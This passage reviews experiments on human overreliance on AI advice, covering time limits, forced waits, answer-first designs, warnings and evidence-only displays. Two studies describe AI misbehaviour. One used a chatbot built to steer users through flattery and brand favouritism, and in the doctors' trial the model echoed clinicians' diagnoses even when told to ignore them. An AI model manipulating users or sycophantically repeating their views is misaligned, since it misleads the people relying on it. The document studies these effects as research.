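People without a time limit still overrelied heavily on AI advice. In Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles, they adopted 41% of the poor recommendations when the AI's answer came first. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, when people asked for advice and it was wrong, they followed it about three times in four. Giving people more time can do little if they already have as much as they want.

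Before relaxing a deadline, an organization can check when answers arrive. People are probably short of time if many answers come in the last few seconds or too late, while a longer limit will probably go unused if most come early. But a visible timer can make people answer early, as it did on the puzzles. A better test is to remove the timer for a randomly chosen group and compare how often people with and without it accept right and wrong advice.

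More time might also work better when combined with a financial incentive, since a penalty for mistakes can do little if people have no time to find them. *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (2026), an ongoing trial by Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky in the AEA RCT Registry, varies the penalty but gives everyone the same time limit, so it can't show whether the two work better together. The researchers plan to have 400 people count objects in images, earning 25 cents for each right answer and losing 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents for each wrong one. The AI is right two-thirds of the time, so copying it earns an average of about four cents per task even at the highest penalty.

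The trial can show whether larger penalties change how people use AI under a time limit, but not whether more time would help. Its registry entry, last updated on 15 September 2026, lists it as ongoing and contains no results. To learn whether time and penalties reinforce each other, researchers would need at least four groups, one for each combination of a short or long time limit and a low or high penalty.

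## Interrupting quick acceptance: waits, requests and questions

Doctors often misdiagnose patients even though they know enough to get the diagnosis right, because they are biased or put the facts together badly. Medical educators have tried two kinds of remedy. Educational strategies use courses and simulations to teach doctors about common errors of judgement in advance. Cognitive forcing functions act at the moment of decision, for instance through a checklist, a "diagnostic time-out" or a requirement to rule out an alternative. Buçinca and colleagues take this distinction from a 2003 article by Pat Croskerry, and cite evidence that forcing functions improve diagnosis more than educational strategies do.

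The same reasoning applies to AI advice. If people accept advice out of habit, they may not think of last month's training when the next recommendation appears, but an interruption can reach them at that moment. Designers can delay or withhold the AI's answer, or ask people questions about the advice.

### What people do while they wait

The simplest interruption is a delay. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) had people make simple visual judgements with an algorithm's help and varied how quickly it responded. When responses were slower, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less, which suggests that the delay didn't just make them more suspicious of algorithms in general.

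The effort model gave little reason to expect a wait to help much unless people started on the problem in the meantime, and some apparently did. *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020) also describes interviews in which participants said they had used the wait to think about the task and to compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's. However, the usual problem with AI advice is catching a good algorithm's occasional mistakes, which is different from telling a good algorithm from a bad one.

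A delay can also make an algorithm look worse than it is. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, ran seven studies with 1,928 people. Participants judged slow predictions from algorithms to be less accurate and were less willing to rely on them. The effect reversed for predictions from humans, where participants took slowness as a good sign.

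A wait may therefore give people time to form their own view, which should help them tell right advice from wrong. It may also lower their opinion of the AI, which should make them reject more advice, right or wrong. An employer who adds a delay and sees people accept less wrong advice cannot tell which effect is responsible without also checking how often they accept right advice.

### The meal experiment of 2021

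Buçinca and colleagues applied the medical idea to AI advice in an experiment with pictures of meals. Participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour. They chose each ingredient from a list of about ten, so someone guessing at random would pick the right one to remove 10% of the time and the best complete swap about 1% of the time.

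A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested four replacements for the one with the most carbohydrates, with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. It was right on 75% of the pictures. On the others, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested removing the second-largest source, which had few carbohydrates. Someone who compared the AI's list with the picture could notice the missing ingredient.

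The experiment tested three forcing designs:

- **Wait.** A message reading "AI is processing the image" stayed on screen for 30 seconds before the advice appeared.
- **On request.** People saw the advice only if they clicked a button.
- **Answer first.** People made both choices alone, then saw the advice and could revise.

The researchers compared these with a condition without AI and two designs that showed the advice and its explanation immediately. One of those two also stated the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Each person worked under two conditions and saw one practice picture and then 12 more in each. The AI was wrong on three of the 12.

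The researchers recruited 260 people online and analysed data from 199. They excluded 49 who kept removing ingredients that were not on the plate and 12 who had seen only exploratory designs that the paper does not report. Participants earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes. Only the best performer in each of three batches received a $3 bonus, so most people had little financial reason to be accurate.

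| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures: removed the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All pictures: best complete swap | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| AI wrong: removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: best complete swap | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| AI wrong: agreed with it on what to remove | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: agreed with it on the complete swap | – | 30% | 26% |

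Buçinca and colleagues measured overreliance as agreement with wrong advice. It fell from 64% to 48% for the choice of what to remove, but only from 30% to 26% for the complete swap, a drop that could be due to chance. The claim that forcing reduced overreliance therefore rests on the choice of what to remove.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice at once were 41 percentage points less likely to remove the right ingredient than people with no AI. Forcing roughly halved this gap, to 22 points, but people would still have done much better on these pictures without the AI.

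### Why overall accuracy did not rise

Forcing made no significant difference to accuracy across all the pictures. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain that it also made people follow correct advice less often. Buçinca and colleagues did not report that comparison, but we can estimate it from their averages. People who saw the advice at once removed the right ingredient on 56% of all pictures and on 8% of the quarter with wrong advice, so they must have removed it on about (56 − 0.25 × 8)/0.75, or 72%, of the pictures with correct advice. The same calculation gives 67% for the forcing designs.

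The five-point drop could be due to chance. If it is real, it offset most of the gain. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of pictures where the AI was wrong, which adds 4.75 points overall, and lowered it by 5 points on the other three-quarters, which subtracts 3.75. If people responded the same way to other AIs, forcing would not change overall accuracy with an AI that is right about 79% of the time, and would lower it with a more accurate one.

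Signal detection sensitivity rose from about 0.2 to about 0.5, which suggests that people became somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong. They also seem to have become somewhat more reluctant to take any advice, right or wrong. Both sensitivity figures are rough because they come from group averages.

People with the forcing designs seem to have used the AI's advice somewhat selectively. For instance, they may have asked for it mainly when they were unsure. Another possible explanation is that they simply ignored the AI more often, by never clicking the button or by sticking to their first answer. If they had ignored it on a random 46% of pictures and otherwise behaved like people who saw the advice at once, they would have removed the right ingredient on 27% of the wrong-advice pictures, which matches the result. But they would have scored only about 57% on the other pictures,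 because people with no AI found the right ingredient on about 40% of those. The estimate for the forcing designs on those pictures is 67%.

### Did one design work better than the others?

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs on any performance measure or rating, and they published only the combined figures.

The experiment was too small to test the effort model's prediction that the three designs would not work equally well. Each design had about 44 people, who saw three pieces of wrong advice each. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a margin of error of about 15 percentage points for the difference between two designs, nearly as large as the effect of forcing on agreement. Researchers would need almost 200 people per design to have a good chance of detecting a ten-point difference. The experiment therefore doesn't show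 that a button, which is easier to add, works as well as making people answer first.

The effect of the wait is also harder to interpret because its message told people that the AI was still working, and Efendić and colleagues' results suggest that slowness alone can make people rely on an algorithm less.

### How people rated the designs

Buçinca and colleagues warn that the designs that reduce overreliance most are the ones people like least, but the direct comparisons show a weaker trade-off. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated their wish to use the system frequently at 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 with immediate advice. Trust was 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 without it. Both differences could be due to chance. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95, compared with 2.64). They liked working with no AI least, at 3.13, and found the task hardest that way.

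The stronger claim, that a remedy has to be unpleasant to work, depends on correlations. People who trusted or liked the AI less did better when it was wrong. But people who distrust an AI will follow less of its bad advice under any design, so these correlations do not show that the unpleasantness is necessary.

People rated the task no more difficult with forcing than with immediate advice (2.84 and 2.86). This fits badly with the theory that forcing works by making people think harder, since we would expect them to notice the extra effort. Forcing may have changed when people thought without adding much effort, or a single question about difficulty may be too crude to detect the change.

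### Need for cognition

The researchers expected forcing to help some people more than others. Participants answered four questions from the need-for-cognition questionnaire, and the researchers divided them into a higher-scoring half and a lower-scoring half.

| | High need for cognition, advice at once | High, forcing | Low need for cognition, advice at once | Low, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
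| AI wrong: agreed on what to remove | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| AI wrong: removed the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| AI wrong: best complete swap | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| All pictures: best complete swap | 44% | 43% | 25% | 21% |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking. That group agreed with wrong advice significantly less often and chose the best swap significantly more often, while neither change was significant in the other group. But this difference in significance does not show that forcing affected the two groups differently. Agreement with wrong advice fell by 20 points among people who enjoy effortful thinking and by 13 points among the others, and the margin of error on that seven-point difference is more than 20 points. Both groups also got significantly better at finding the right ingredient, by similar amounts.

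The high group also agreed with wrong advice more often to begin with, 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the low group. This seems to contradict Shaw and Nave, who found more cognitive surrender among people low in need for cognition. Part of the explanation is that the low group made more mistakes of their own. When the AI was wrong and its advice appeared at once, they chose some other wrong ingredient 38% of the time, compared with 16% for the high group. Agreement with the AI is a poor measure of deference when people who disagree with it often make other mistakes.

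Among people high in need for cognition, trust in the AI fell from 3.89 to 3.56 with cognitive forcing, and desire for frequent use fell from 3.75 to 3.44. Ratings from people low in need for cognition did not change significantly. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that this second group might benefit from stricter designs and still accept them, but they did not test this.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* later cited this finding as one reason for considering need for cognition when adapting AI support to individuals. However, the 2021 data are also compatible with equal benefits for both groups, so an employer would need better evidence before using a questionnaire to assign staff to different designs.

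### Asking questions about the advice

A question can direct a person's attention to the place where the AI is likely to have gone wrong, while a wait or a required click leaves them free to think about anything. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts. Such a plan lists the steps for carrying out a request, and AI systems that handle long tasks often show one.

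In one task, participants had to analyse a long set of product reviews. When they clicked a button, an AI produced a plan and a draft. Three of the four groups had to answer short questions about the plan before they could review the draft. One group identified the plan's unstated assumptions, another described how the outcome would change if a key step were different, and a third did both. Participants then judged whether the AI's output was ready, so overreliance here means accepting output that was not ready.

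The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing cognitive load. Participants, however, thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so an organisation that picks a design by asking its staff which one helped could choose the wrong one. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that combining the two sets may be ineffective or even harmful. Perhaps people answered the longer list with less care.

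One possible reason for the difference is that flawed plans often rest on a wrong assumption. Imagining a different third step may teach someone how the plan works without revealing whether it suits the request. If this is right, the best question depends on the AI's typical mistakes, and a question that helps with writing plans may not help with medical images.

Ghosh and colleagues say the 2021 experiment required people to consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong, but none of its three reported designs asked for this. This matters when choosing a remedy, because evidence that a wait or a button works does not show that a question does, and vice versa.

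Some separate evidence supports using questions. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry and colleagues, 2023) framed an AI's explanations as questions. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who received these questions judged information better than people who received ordinary causal explanations or no feedback.

### A forced reply compared with a plain warning

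Poonsiriwong and colleagues' own preregistered experiment is less encouraging. In it, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. A separate program monitored the conversation for manipulation and showed its warnings through an animated dog.

One group saw a warning whenever the program detected manipulation. Another saw the same warnings and also had to write a response. Two more groups learned about manipulative tactics before they started, with or without a forced response, and a control group had no help. The researchers measured how often people followed the recommendations that the chatbot steered them towards. This is close to overreliance but not the same, because a hotel that the chatbot pushes may still be a good choice.

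| | Complied with steered recommendations |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Warning at the time | 53.7% |
| Warning at the time, plus a written response | 63.0% |

Only the plain warning significantly reduced compliance. Adding the written response brought no detectable benefit, but the experiment does not show that it weakened the warning either. With only about 30 people per group, the difference between 53.7% and 63.0% could be due to chance.

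The warning shows people which piece of advice to doubt, whereas a forcing function such as a 30-second wait is the same whether the advice is right or wrong. In the effort model, the warning lowers a person's estimate of the AI's accuracy when that estimate is too high, and people can benefit without extra thought. This works only if something else can detect bad advice. Without such a detector, a designer can offer only a general warning or an interruption.

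General warnings can also help, as one did in the *Check the box!* hiring experiment. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments (616 people in total) that used a message stressing that the AI could be wrong. Most participants classified 60 tissue samples with a biased AI's help and then 25 more without it. The warning reduced how much people adopted the AI's bias, and it required no written reply, delay or extra click. However, a general warning can also make people reject correct advice.

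### Leaving out part of the explanation

Another way to make people think is to give them an incomplete explanation. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested this in two studies in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network in which each link had a length. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

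People given partial explanations relied on wrong suggestions less than people given none, but full explanations worked even better. The study therefore supports partial explanations only when the alternative is no explanation. People high in need for cognition benefited more from explanations and performed better.

This result fits the effort model better than the theory behind forcing. If the main obstacle were that people don't bother to think, as the forcing theory assumes, an explanation with gaps should have helped more than a complete one. Under the effort model, a complete explanation helps because it leaves less to work out when someone has to check a path, just as the drawn route in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes made a wrong exit easy to spot.

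An explanation makes checking easier only if it exposes the step that went wrong. In the 2021 experiment, people who immediately saw a full explanation found the right ingredient on only 8% of the pictures where the AI's advice was wrong. The explanations gave carbohydrate and flavour estimates for the suggested replacements, but the AI's mistake was missing an ingredient, so the estimates could be accurate even though the swap was wrong.

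### When people write with the AI

In all the choice tasks above, people either take the AI's answer or give another one, but when they produce text, they can combine the AI's answer with their own. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025), 34 people each completed eight tasks, using a reference document to produce answers to questions about workplace benefits and similar topics. A language model drafted the answers, and some drafts contained hallucinations, meaning statements the document did not support.

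The researchers tested three forcing designs, called Highlighting, Formulate and Read First. Text produced with forcing was better overall, but forcing did not significantly reduce how much hallucinations lowered its quality. People often had a correct answer of their own and then added the AI's text to it, even where the two conflicted.

Such a person did the independent thinking that forcing is meant to produce and still passed along the AI's mistake. The designs apparently got people to work out their own answer but not to choose between it and the AI's. A design for writing tasks may need a further step, such as making people resolve any contradiction before they can submit, but this study did not test one.

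Participants in the Formulate condition used more of the AI's text on tasks without the forcing step. Ashktorab and colleagues suspect that these participants were making up for their earlier effort. If so, an organisation that forces people to think about some cases could lead them to think less about the rest. The study had only 34 participants, so it is better for identifying such behaviours than for measuring how common they are, and it could have missed a moderate benefit against hallucinations.

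### Biased advice in mental health emergencies

Forcing designs failed most clearly on decisions with much higher stakes than meals or grammar. *Impacts of Cognitive Forcing and Need for Cognition* (Vejandla, Ray and colleagues, 2026) tested three such designs with 373 participants, who made decisions about the risk of psychiatric violence. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, none reduced the bias from the AI's recommendations, and the failure was greatest among people low in need for cognition.

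*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) found a different remedy that did work in a similar setting. In the study, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read about people in a mental health crisis and decided whether to send medical help or the police. Their decisions were unbiased without AI advice. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Their decisions stayed unbiased when the same AI only attached a descriptive flag to the case, without recommending a response.

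A flag gives people information without a recommendation, so they have to decide for themselves what to do with it, whereas a forcing function leaves the recommendation in place for them to resist. That may be why the flag worked where forcing did not, but no experiment has compared the two directly. If people pay less attention to a flag than to a recommendation, a biased AI will probably harm their decisions less, but an accurate one will probably help them less too.

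### Doctors and frequent interruptions

Experts should not be assumed to be safe from overreliance. Recommendations swayed clinicians as well as lay people in the 2022 study, and wrong suggestions misled experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review that describes the mammogram experiment, adds that language models may make doctors still more likely to accept bad advice, because fluent and assured text can convey more confidence than it deserves. The review calls this concern plausible but says the studies it identified had not tested it directly.

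Doctors already work with many interruptions, so on a ward they may dismiss a prompt that would catch an online participant's attention. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, notes that some research has found that forcing functions made automation bias worse, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. A hospital cannot assume that a design tested on a dozen pictures of meals will still work when doctors see several hundred alerts a day.

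Research on computer security offers evidence on how to interrupt people well. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Jenkins and colleagues in which people disregarded security messages much less when the messages came at a less busy moment instead of in the middle of another task. They also cite a 2013 study by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, in which blocking risky actions until people had looked at the important information made them two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. Both results suggest that an interruption should come when a person is about to act and should point to something specific, although installing software is a different kind of decision from accepting a diagnosis.

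### What could explain the mixed results

The experiments differ in too many ways for any single comparison to show why forcing worked in some and failed in others, but three differences seem most important.

One factor is whether a second look can reveal the AI's mistake. The missing ingredient was visible in the meal picture, and anyone could add up the lengths in a graph. A person judging whether a patient will become violent has no such check, because nothing in the file would show that the AI is wrong. Extra thought may then produce only more reasons for the AI's answer. The experiments on pay showed much the same pattern, with rewards helping on mazes but not on hotel reviews.

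The studies also differ in **what they compared forcing with**. In the meal experiment, people who saw the advice at once did so badly when it was wrong that almost any change might have helped. De Jong and colleagues found that full explanations, which made checking easier, worked better than their partial ones. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that forcing people to reply added no detectable benefit over a warning that already pointed to the problem. Forcing looks best when the alternative is an interface that encourages quick acceptance and doesn't help people find mistakes. A designer who can show where the AI went wrong, or warn people when it probably has, should try that before making them wait.

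The design of the intervention also matters. Ghosh and colleagues held the task constant and found that one set of questions reduced overreliance more than another, and that asking both was no improvement. "Cognitive forcing" therefore covers too many designs to support a general claim that it works or fails. The failure in psychiatric decisions is evidence against the three designs that Vejandla and colleagues used there, but it does not show that every question or delay would fail in that setting.

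Need for cognition explains less than its frequent mention suggests. In the psychiatric study, the failure was most marked among people with low scores, which agrees with the pattern Buçinca and colleagues reported. De Jong and colleagues found that people with high scores benefited more, but from explanations in general. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, thinking dispositions affected how likely people were to revise their judgements, while overreliance depended mainly on the design. This last finding is the most useful if it holds up, because an organisation can change a design more easily than its employees' personalities.

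These later experiments used different tasks, different interruptions and in some cases different measures from the 2021 one, so a failure to find the same effect could mean that the original result was a fluke or only that it does not extend to those conditions. Answering first has some later support. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, for example, trainee teachers who judged first repeated misleading advice less often. The evidence that the 30-second wait and the request button protect against an AI's occasional mistakes is weaker, because the 2021 experiment showed only that the three designs worked on average.

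## Having people answer before they see the AI's answer

In an answer-first design, people record an answer before they see the AI's answer and can then revise their own. Results for this design were not reported separately in the 2021 meal experiment, so the evidence has to come from other studies.

One argument for having people answer first is that it keeps them from anchoring on the AI's answer, because they have to look at the evidence before they see the AI's advice. Recording an answer also lets people see when they disagree with the AI. If they see the AI's answer immediately, they may never notice that they would have said something else.

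To see how useful disagreement can be, suppose a person is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases, an AI is right on 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 cases:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right at first | 72 | 8 |
| Person wrong at first | 18 | 2 |

They disagree on 26 cases, which include eight of the AI's ten mistakes. The person can leave the other 74 alone, since 72 of those answers are right, and spend the effort on the 26. (If the person and the AI tend to fail on the same cases, more of the AI's mistakes will be hidden among the agreements.)

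But the AI is right in 18 of the 26 disagreements. A person who always keeps their first answer gets 80 right, the same as without the AI, while a person who always switches to the AI's answer gets 90. Getting more than 90 takes some skill at telling when the AI is wrong. For example, someone who switches in 15 of the 18 cases where the AI is right, and keeps their own answer in six of the eight where it is wrong, gets 93.

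The main worry about this design is that people will defend their first answers too much. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, cite research on sunk costs and on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They also cite a finding by Kirkebøen and colleagues that people who reverse a decision regret it more, even though reversing improves the outcome.

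### Risk scores and X-rays

An early test used risk scores like those that courts and banks buy. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), asked 1,156 people to estimate the chance that criminal defendants would be rearrested before trial or fail to appear, and 732 people to estimate the chance that borrowers would default. Each person judged 40 real past cases. One group worked without the algorithm, and another saw its estimate beside the case. Four other groups had variations on this, including one in which people gave their own estimate, then saw the algorithm's and were asked again.

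The answer-first group made the most accurate predictions in both settings, but no group relied on the algorithm more where it was more accurate.

The scoring method may explain how both could be true. Each prediction scored 1 minus the squared difference between the estimated risk and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 for repayment). If a borrower repays, a person who estimated 50% scores 0.75 and an algorithm that estimated 30% scores 0.91, for an average of 0.83. The midpoint, 40%, scores 0.84. Under this method, the midpoint of two different estimates always scores higher than the average of their scores, whether or not the borrower repays. People who had written down their own estimate could therefore gain by moving halfway to the algorithm's, even if they couldn't tell when it was wrong.

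Fogliato and colleagues describe the gain from answering first as marginal. They add that another experiment with a similar set-up detected no effect of order on anchoring or performance.

In their own study, 19 veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present in each. Eleven saw the AI's assessments from the start. The other eight recorded their diagnoses, clicked a button to reveal the AI's assessments and could then revise their diagnoses.

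| | AI's assessments shown at once | Radiologist answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Reported a finding that the AI did not flag | 7% | 8% |
| Accuracy where the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |

The two rows that separate right from wrong AI assessments cover only findings on which experts usually agree, because the correct answer is more certain there. Radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less in both rows. With so few participants, all these differences are uncertain. The drop from 71% to 65% is significant only by the researchers' lenient standard (p = 0.07 in a one-sided test), and the four-point gain where the AI was wrong has a margin of error of about nine points.

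The fall in agreement came mostly from non-urgent findings. Radiologists reported 76% of the flagged non-urgent findings when they saw the AI's flags immediately and 65% when they answered first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists put more effort into critical findings regardless of what the AI showed, but they chose to make this comparison only after seeing the results.

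After seeing the AI's answers, the eight radiologists who had answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. The AI was right on 94% of findings overall, more than either group, so it was probably right in many of the cases where they disagreed with it and kept their answer. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion.

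### Doctors with the AI first or second

Doctors in a more recent trial were much more willing to revise their answers. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 US doctors to use a customised version of GPT-4 that gave its opinion either before or after they gave theirs. The doctors had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps.

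In the AI-first group, 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the AI-second group, 43 doctors answered using their usual resources, such as medical databases and web searches, then pasted their answers into the system and either kept or revised them. Graders scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing which group it came from.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Usual resources only | 75% |
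| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The "usual resources" score comes from the AI-second doctors' first answers, so part of their seven-point gain may come from trying the same case twice.

The order made no reliable difference to the total score. The AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher than the group that answered first (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points lower to 7.6 points higher). Everett and colleagues (2026) designed the trial to detect a ten-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Still, the interval makes it unlikely that answering first raised scores by more than about two points.

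The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. The researchers call the whole trial exploratory, and this was one of several comparisons, but the total score also favored the AI-first group over the group that answered first.

After the AI-second doctors saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. All 14 doctors who had no further conversation with the AI still changed something. The AI-second doctors may have revised more than the veterinary radiologists because the system set out where doctor and AI agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis, and because a doctor can add a diagnosis to a list without withdrawing the others. The 12 lower scores show that advice can do harm here too. But the trial does not measure overreliance,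 because the researchers did not plant any wrong advice or report results separately for right and wrong advice.

The trial also found a problem specific to chatbots. Doctors in the AI-second group pasted their own answers into the chatbot, and it tended to repeat them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time in the AI-second group and 3% in the AI-first group. The model sometimes did this even when instructed to disregard the doctor's answer. This defeats the purpose of the design, because agreement in the worked example is reassuring only because the two answers are independent. If the AI copies a doctor's mistake, the doctor gets false confirmation instead of a useful disagreement.

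*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes the same danger and suggests recording the clinician's and the model's judgements separately, before either has access to the other's. This is untested but easy to do, since the software only has to give the model the case without the clinician's judgement.

A clinic might also have doctors make their own assessment before seeing the AI's because patients may prefer it. In one of the two experiments in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read about medical consultations disliked doctors' use of diagnostic AI, except when the doctor had formed an independent assessment first. Their willingness to follow the doctor's advice varied less. The experiment did not test whether assessing first leads to better diagnoses.

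### AI summaries before or after reviews

When a website puts an AI summary above its customer reviews, shoppers see the AI's summary first. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this order with 278 people and four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants rated each product from its description, then again after seeing either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and once more after seeing the other. The researchers edited real summaries to make a favourable and an unfavourable version of each.

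The AI summary moved people's ratings of how they felt about the product in its direction by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, and by 0.4 points when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second. People also underestimated the summary, ranking it as more helpful than the reviews in only 16% of cases, though it moved their ratings more in about 28%.

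Everyone in this experiment recorded a rating before the AI summary appeared, but this was not enough to keep the summary from influencing people. The summary had less influence when they had also read the reviews. Asking people to answer first may therefore do little to reduce overreliance if they haven't examined the evidence.

The experiment shows anchoring rather than overreliance, because there was no correct opinion of a dog leash to compare the ratings with. It is also quite reasonable for people who have just read the reviews to be less influenced by a summary of them, since the summary should contain nothing new.

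### Better discrimination or just less agreement

An experiment with trainee teachers gives the best evidence that answering first can help people tell right advice from wrong. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* compared 80 trainees who judged first with 80 who saw the AI's recommendation first. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, the trainees chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. Half of the recommendations were misleading. In one scenario, a student rarely volunteered in class but took notes and completed tasks, and the misleading recommendation treated the student's silence as a lack of engagement.

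The study reports its results as odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Judging first cut the odds of fully adopting a misleading recommendation by 60% and a correct one by 18%, though the 18% drop could be due to chance. If the trainees had only become more suspicious of all advice, both odds should have fallen by roughly the same proportion.

Suppose that trainees who saw the recommendation first adopted 80% of the right recommendations and 50% of the misleading ones (both figures are invented). If they judged first instead, they would adopt about 77% and 29%, and their signal detection sensitivity, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, would rise from 0.84 to about 1.3. However, the estimate for right advice is imprecise, and the data are also compatible with a fall from 80% to 71%. If the AI is nearly always right, a fall that large would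 lose more right answers than judging first would gain.

By the same calculation, though, the veterinary radiologists who answered first were no better at telling the AI's right assessments from its wrong ones. Each finding was either present or absent, so we can work out from their accuracy how often they agreed with the AI. Those who saw the AI's assessments at once agreed with 96% of the right ones and 38% of the wrong ones, a sensitivity of about 2.1. Those who answered first agreed slightly less often, with 94% of the right ones and 34% of the wrong ones, a sensitivity of about 2.0. The study had only 19 participants, so it could have missed a moderate improvement.

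The results from Swaroop and colleagues' logic puzzles fall somewhere in between. When timed, people who answered first followed fewer poor recommendations than people who saw the AI's answer first, and their average score was no lower. They evidently did not reject much good advice along with the poor advice, but the study did not measure this directly.

The results may differ because the trainee teachers could find the AI's mistakes on their own more easily than the radiologists could. Each misleading teaching recommendation conflicted with evidence in the scenario, so a trainee who had read the scenario carefully had grounds to object. The X-rays were harder because the researchers had deliberately picked many that experts disagreed on. The AI's error rate may also matter. Half of the teaching recommendations were wrong, so trainees were often right to keep their own answers, whereas the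 radiologists were resisting advice from an AI that was more accurate than they were.

On this evidence, people who answer first usually agree with the AI less, but they get better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice only when examining the case themselves gives them a good reason to disagree.

### Leaving out the AI's verdict

A stricter version of the design never shows the AI's answer, so people can't copy it. The AI still helps in other ways, such as by finding evidence.

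Jain and colleagues tested this in their fact-checking study. The results below cover the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. Sensitivity is how much more often people's answers matched the AI's verdict when it was right than when it was wrong, whether or not they saw the verdict.

| What people saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Sensitivity |
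|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.85 |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 1.18 |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 42% | 0.88 |

People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict agreed with it far more, but they were hardly better than unaided people at telling its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Showing people only the quotations improved their accuracy by eight points where the AI was right and did not detectably reduce it where the AI was wrong. Across all 280 sentences, accuracy rose from about 67% to 73%.

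The improvement seems to have come from the selection of quotations. People who saw only a list of search results did no better than people working alone, and neither did people who saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts. Jain and colleagues point out that the quotations may be accurate and useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them, which would explain why the quotations did no harm.

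Evidence without a verdict was the best of nine displays, so luck may have exaggerated its lead. In a later round, when the pool of participants had more practice, it no longer improved accuracy. At the rates in the table, the full display, which adds the verdict, would also lead to more right answers if the AI were right more than about 77% of the time.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which few people clicked on links to an AI's sources. Warren and colleagues instead put two evidence documents inside the fact-checking screen, next to the AI's verdict, and 64% of their 208 participants opened both documents for every claim. Among participants who saw only the AI's verdict and how certain it was, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that also saw a written explanation.

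Participants could use the AI's prediction or ask for more research. Although they read the evidence, they used 36% of the wrong predictions, compared with 73% of the right ones. Every group saw the AI's prediction, so the experiment cannot show whether hiding it would have lowered the 36% figure.

In Benk and Miller's experiment, people judged whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. A "hypothesis-driven" group could explore the evidence and the uncertainty around it but received no recommendation. Its accuracy and sensitivity were no different from those of the groups that received recommendations, and it took longer, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for people who saw a plain recommendation.

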